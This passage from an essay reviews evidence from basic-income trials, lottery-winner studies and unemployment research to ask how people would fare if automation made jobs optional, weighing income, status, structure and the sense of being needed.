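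German recipients spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and slept longer. They also gave away 7 to 8% of the money and saved a third of it. Jürgen Schupp, the study's lead researcher, said in *Debunking the social hammock myth*, an interview with the basic income campaign UBIE, that he had expected more volunteering and self-employment. Neither rose significantly, though a modest rise would have been hard to detect with 107 recipients.

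In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. For most of them, the money replaced benefits of a similar size, so the trial tested the effect of removing conditions more than the effect of extra money. In the year the researchers examined, recipients worked 78 days on average, six more than the control group, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). Finland tightened the rules for other unemployment benefits partway through the trial, so it is unclear whether the payments caused even that difference.

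Finnish recipients also reported less depression and loneliness, but only 23% of the people contacted answered the survey. In longer interviews, some said the money had allowed them to volunteer or care for a relative. The researchers concluded that the money made people who were already active more active, but did not solve the problems of those whose lives were already difficult. Free time in general could have the same effect.

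### What lottery winners do

The participants knew the trials would end after two or three years. Three years of $1,000 a month is $36,000, which is not enough to retire on at 30. In the last year of the American trial, recipients did more to look for work, and the Germans' saving also suggests they were preparing for the payments to stop. Lottery prizes are better evidence on this point because winners can keep the money for life.

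Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. They compared people who had the same chance of each prize, so only luck determined who won more. A prize of a million kronor, or about $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by 5.5% of the average, and the drop lasted more than ten years. Winners mostly worked shorter hours. They were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

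Each extra $100 of wealth reduced Americans' yearly earnings by $2.30, about twice the $1.10 reduction in Sweden, according to *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023), which used tax records from 1999 to 2016. The reduction was $1.30 in the poorest quarter of American households and $3.10 in the richest.

They also worked out that when a household uses an extra dollar of unearned income, it earns 50 cents less that year and pays 10 cents less tax on its earnings, so it has 60 cents more to spend. The table applies this rate and those from the other studies to the $100,000 a year that a universal high income might pay.

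| Evidence | Earnings given up per extra dollar | Fall in yearly earnings with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish lotteries, winners aged 60 | 4 cents | $4,000 |
| American trial, recipients' own earnings | 16 cents | $16,000 |
| Swedish lotteries, winners aged 20 | 17 cents | $17,000 |
| American lotteries | 50 cents | $50,000 |

Someone who earns $60,000 would keep working most of her hours at the first three rates. At the last, she would earn only $10,000 by working about seven hours a week. All four figures extrapolate far beyond most of the evidence, because few people in these studies received anything close to $100,000 a year, and people may react differently once they have enough to live on comfortably.

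The figures are also based on her hourly pay staying the same. At $2.20 an hour, a 40-hour week would add $88 to a payment of about $1,920. Hardly anyone would do a job they disliked for that. Those who kept working would do it because they liked the work or what came with it, which is how Musk describes optional work.

It is less certain whether winning the lottery makes people happier. In earlier studies reviewed by Bohmann and colleagues, mental health improved in some, didn't change in one and may have worsened in another. Life satisfaction rose in most of the studies they cite.

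### What a job provides besides pay

When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, most families lost their wages. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist, went to live among them with a team of researchers. The villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had plenty of time to read and the library had stopped charging. Men walked more slowly and struggled to say what they had done all day. Women had lost wages too, but they still had to run their households on less money, and their days kept more structure.

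Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. People can find each of these elsewhere, but a job provides all five together, even to people who never think about them.

Unemployment seems to damage mental health. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined the results of more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of those with jobs. Some of the gap exists because people with poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that followed the same people over time found that they became more distressed after losing work and recovered when they found it.

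In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Winkelmann and Winkelmann followed German men and estimated that lost income accounted for only a small part of the fall in their life satisfaction when they became unemployed. A universal high income could therefore replace all of a person's wages and still leave much of the harm of losing a job.

But many retired people are content without jobs, as Musk told Isaacson. Studies disagree on whether retirement lengthens life. Fitzpatrick and Moore (2018) found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, the age at which they can first claim a Social Security pension and many stop working. Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2017) studied Dutch civil servants whom the government had offered an early pension, and found that retiring early made men less likely to die within five years. The effect probably depends on what people retire from,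 whether they wanted to retire, and what they do next, which for Americans over 65 includes watching more than four hours of television a day.

A newer experiment in Marienthal offered a job to residents who had been unemployed for a long time. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) presents it and the German payments as rival ways to reform welfare. Lukas Lehner and Maximilian Kasy evaluated the experiment and found that participants gained in income, security and most of the things on Jahoda's list, including status, social contact and a sense of purpose. In INET Oxford's *Employment pilots point to better options for welfare reform*, Kasy concludes from the two trials that "everyone wants to work", because everyone who was offered a guaranteed job accepted it and the recipients of the German payments kept their jobs.

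That claim is too strong. The guaranteed jobs paid more than the benefits people were living on, so some may have accepted them for the money, and the Germans knew their payments would end after three years. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people would choose to do nothing.

### If nobody needed a job

None of these studies tests the world Musk predicts. The trial payments were too small or too brief to replace a career, and lottery winners are few and chose to play. Above all, everyone else still had to work. Bernhard and her colleagues warn that the effects of a larger-scale basic income are hard to predict, since a hundred million people could change a country's wages, prices or customs in a way that 107 can't.

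The evidence is more useful if we ask which losses from unemployment would remain once jobs were optional. Lost income would not be one of them if the payments really arrived.

Much of the loss of status might disappear too, because the shame of having no job depends on other people having one. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployed people in Britain felt less bad when more of the people around them were also out of work. The clearest evidence comes from *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014), which followed long-term unemployed Germans as they reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they hadn't been working before, yet their life satisfaction rose when they could call themselves retired. In a society where nobody was expected to work, people could feel that relief at 30. They would probably still compete for status in other ways, such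 as sport, beauty or local politics.

Free time would also be easier to enjoy if friends had it too. Young and Lim (2014), in *Time as a Network Good*, found that unemployed Americans feel much better at weekends, when they have more people to spend time with. The improvement is almost as large as it is for workers, even though unemployed people have every day free.

The structure and activity of a job would be harder to replace. Factory workers have set hours, while people who don't need a job have to organise their own weeks, and some are much better at that than others. *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (Knabe et al., 2010) found that unemployed Germans enjoyed their days about as much as employed ones, because they spent more time on pleasant things. They were still less satisfied with their lives as a whole, so people evidently want more than pleasant days, although some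 of that dissatisfaction would come from the lost income and status.

The sense of being needed is what these studies test least. In Finland, someone used her basic income to drive elderly neighbours to hospital, which was useful. If free robotaxis did the driving, the neighbours wouldn't need her, though they might still want her to come in for coffee. Looking after children, visiting lonely people and running a choir depend much more on who is doing them, so they are better candidates to replace work than volunteering that consists of lifting, driving or filling in forms.

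People who think work anchors life can point to Marienthal, and to the German recipients, who could afford to work much less but mostly chose not to. Bohmann and colleagues think the recipients' wellbeing probably improved partly because they kept their jobs. In *AI, work and the work life balance*, a reply to Musk, the former British cabinet minister Redwood objects to the usual contrast between work and life, because work is part of life and not everything outside it is freedom or fun. Someone may give up a job to clean the house and care for a sick parent, for example, which is not leisure.

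The opposing view is that people have organised their lives around jobs because they had to, and would learn to do without them. Recipients in both the American and German trials enjoyed at least some of their extra time, and the wives of Marienthal had structured days without an employer. Some people also become busier after they retire. Children who grew up without expecting a career might adapt more easily than 50-year-olds who have had one for decades, though a three-year trial could not test that.

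People might need only a little paid work to get its mental health benefits. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), Kamerāde and colleagues followed more than 70,000 people in Britain and found that taking a job of eight hours a week or less cut the risk of mental health problems by about 30%, and that longer hours brought no further benefit. If everyone who now has a job in the United States worked eight hours a week instead of 34, total hours would fall to less than a quarter of today's. Machines could do the rest and still leave everyone a day's work a week, as long as customers or the law kept enough jobs for people.

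Those eight hours of work might do less good once machines could do the same work. The people in the British study had jobs that somebody needed them to do. A woman who knows that a robot could finish her shift in ten minutes, and that her employer keeps her on for her sake, would still have colleagues and a reason to get up in the morning, but she might not feel useful.
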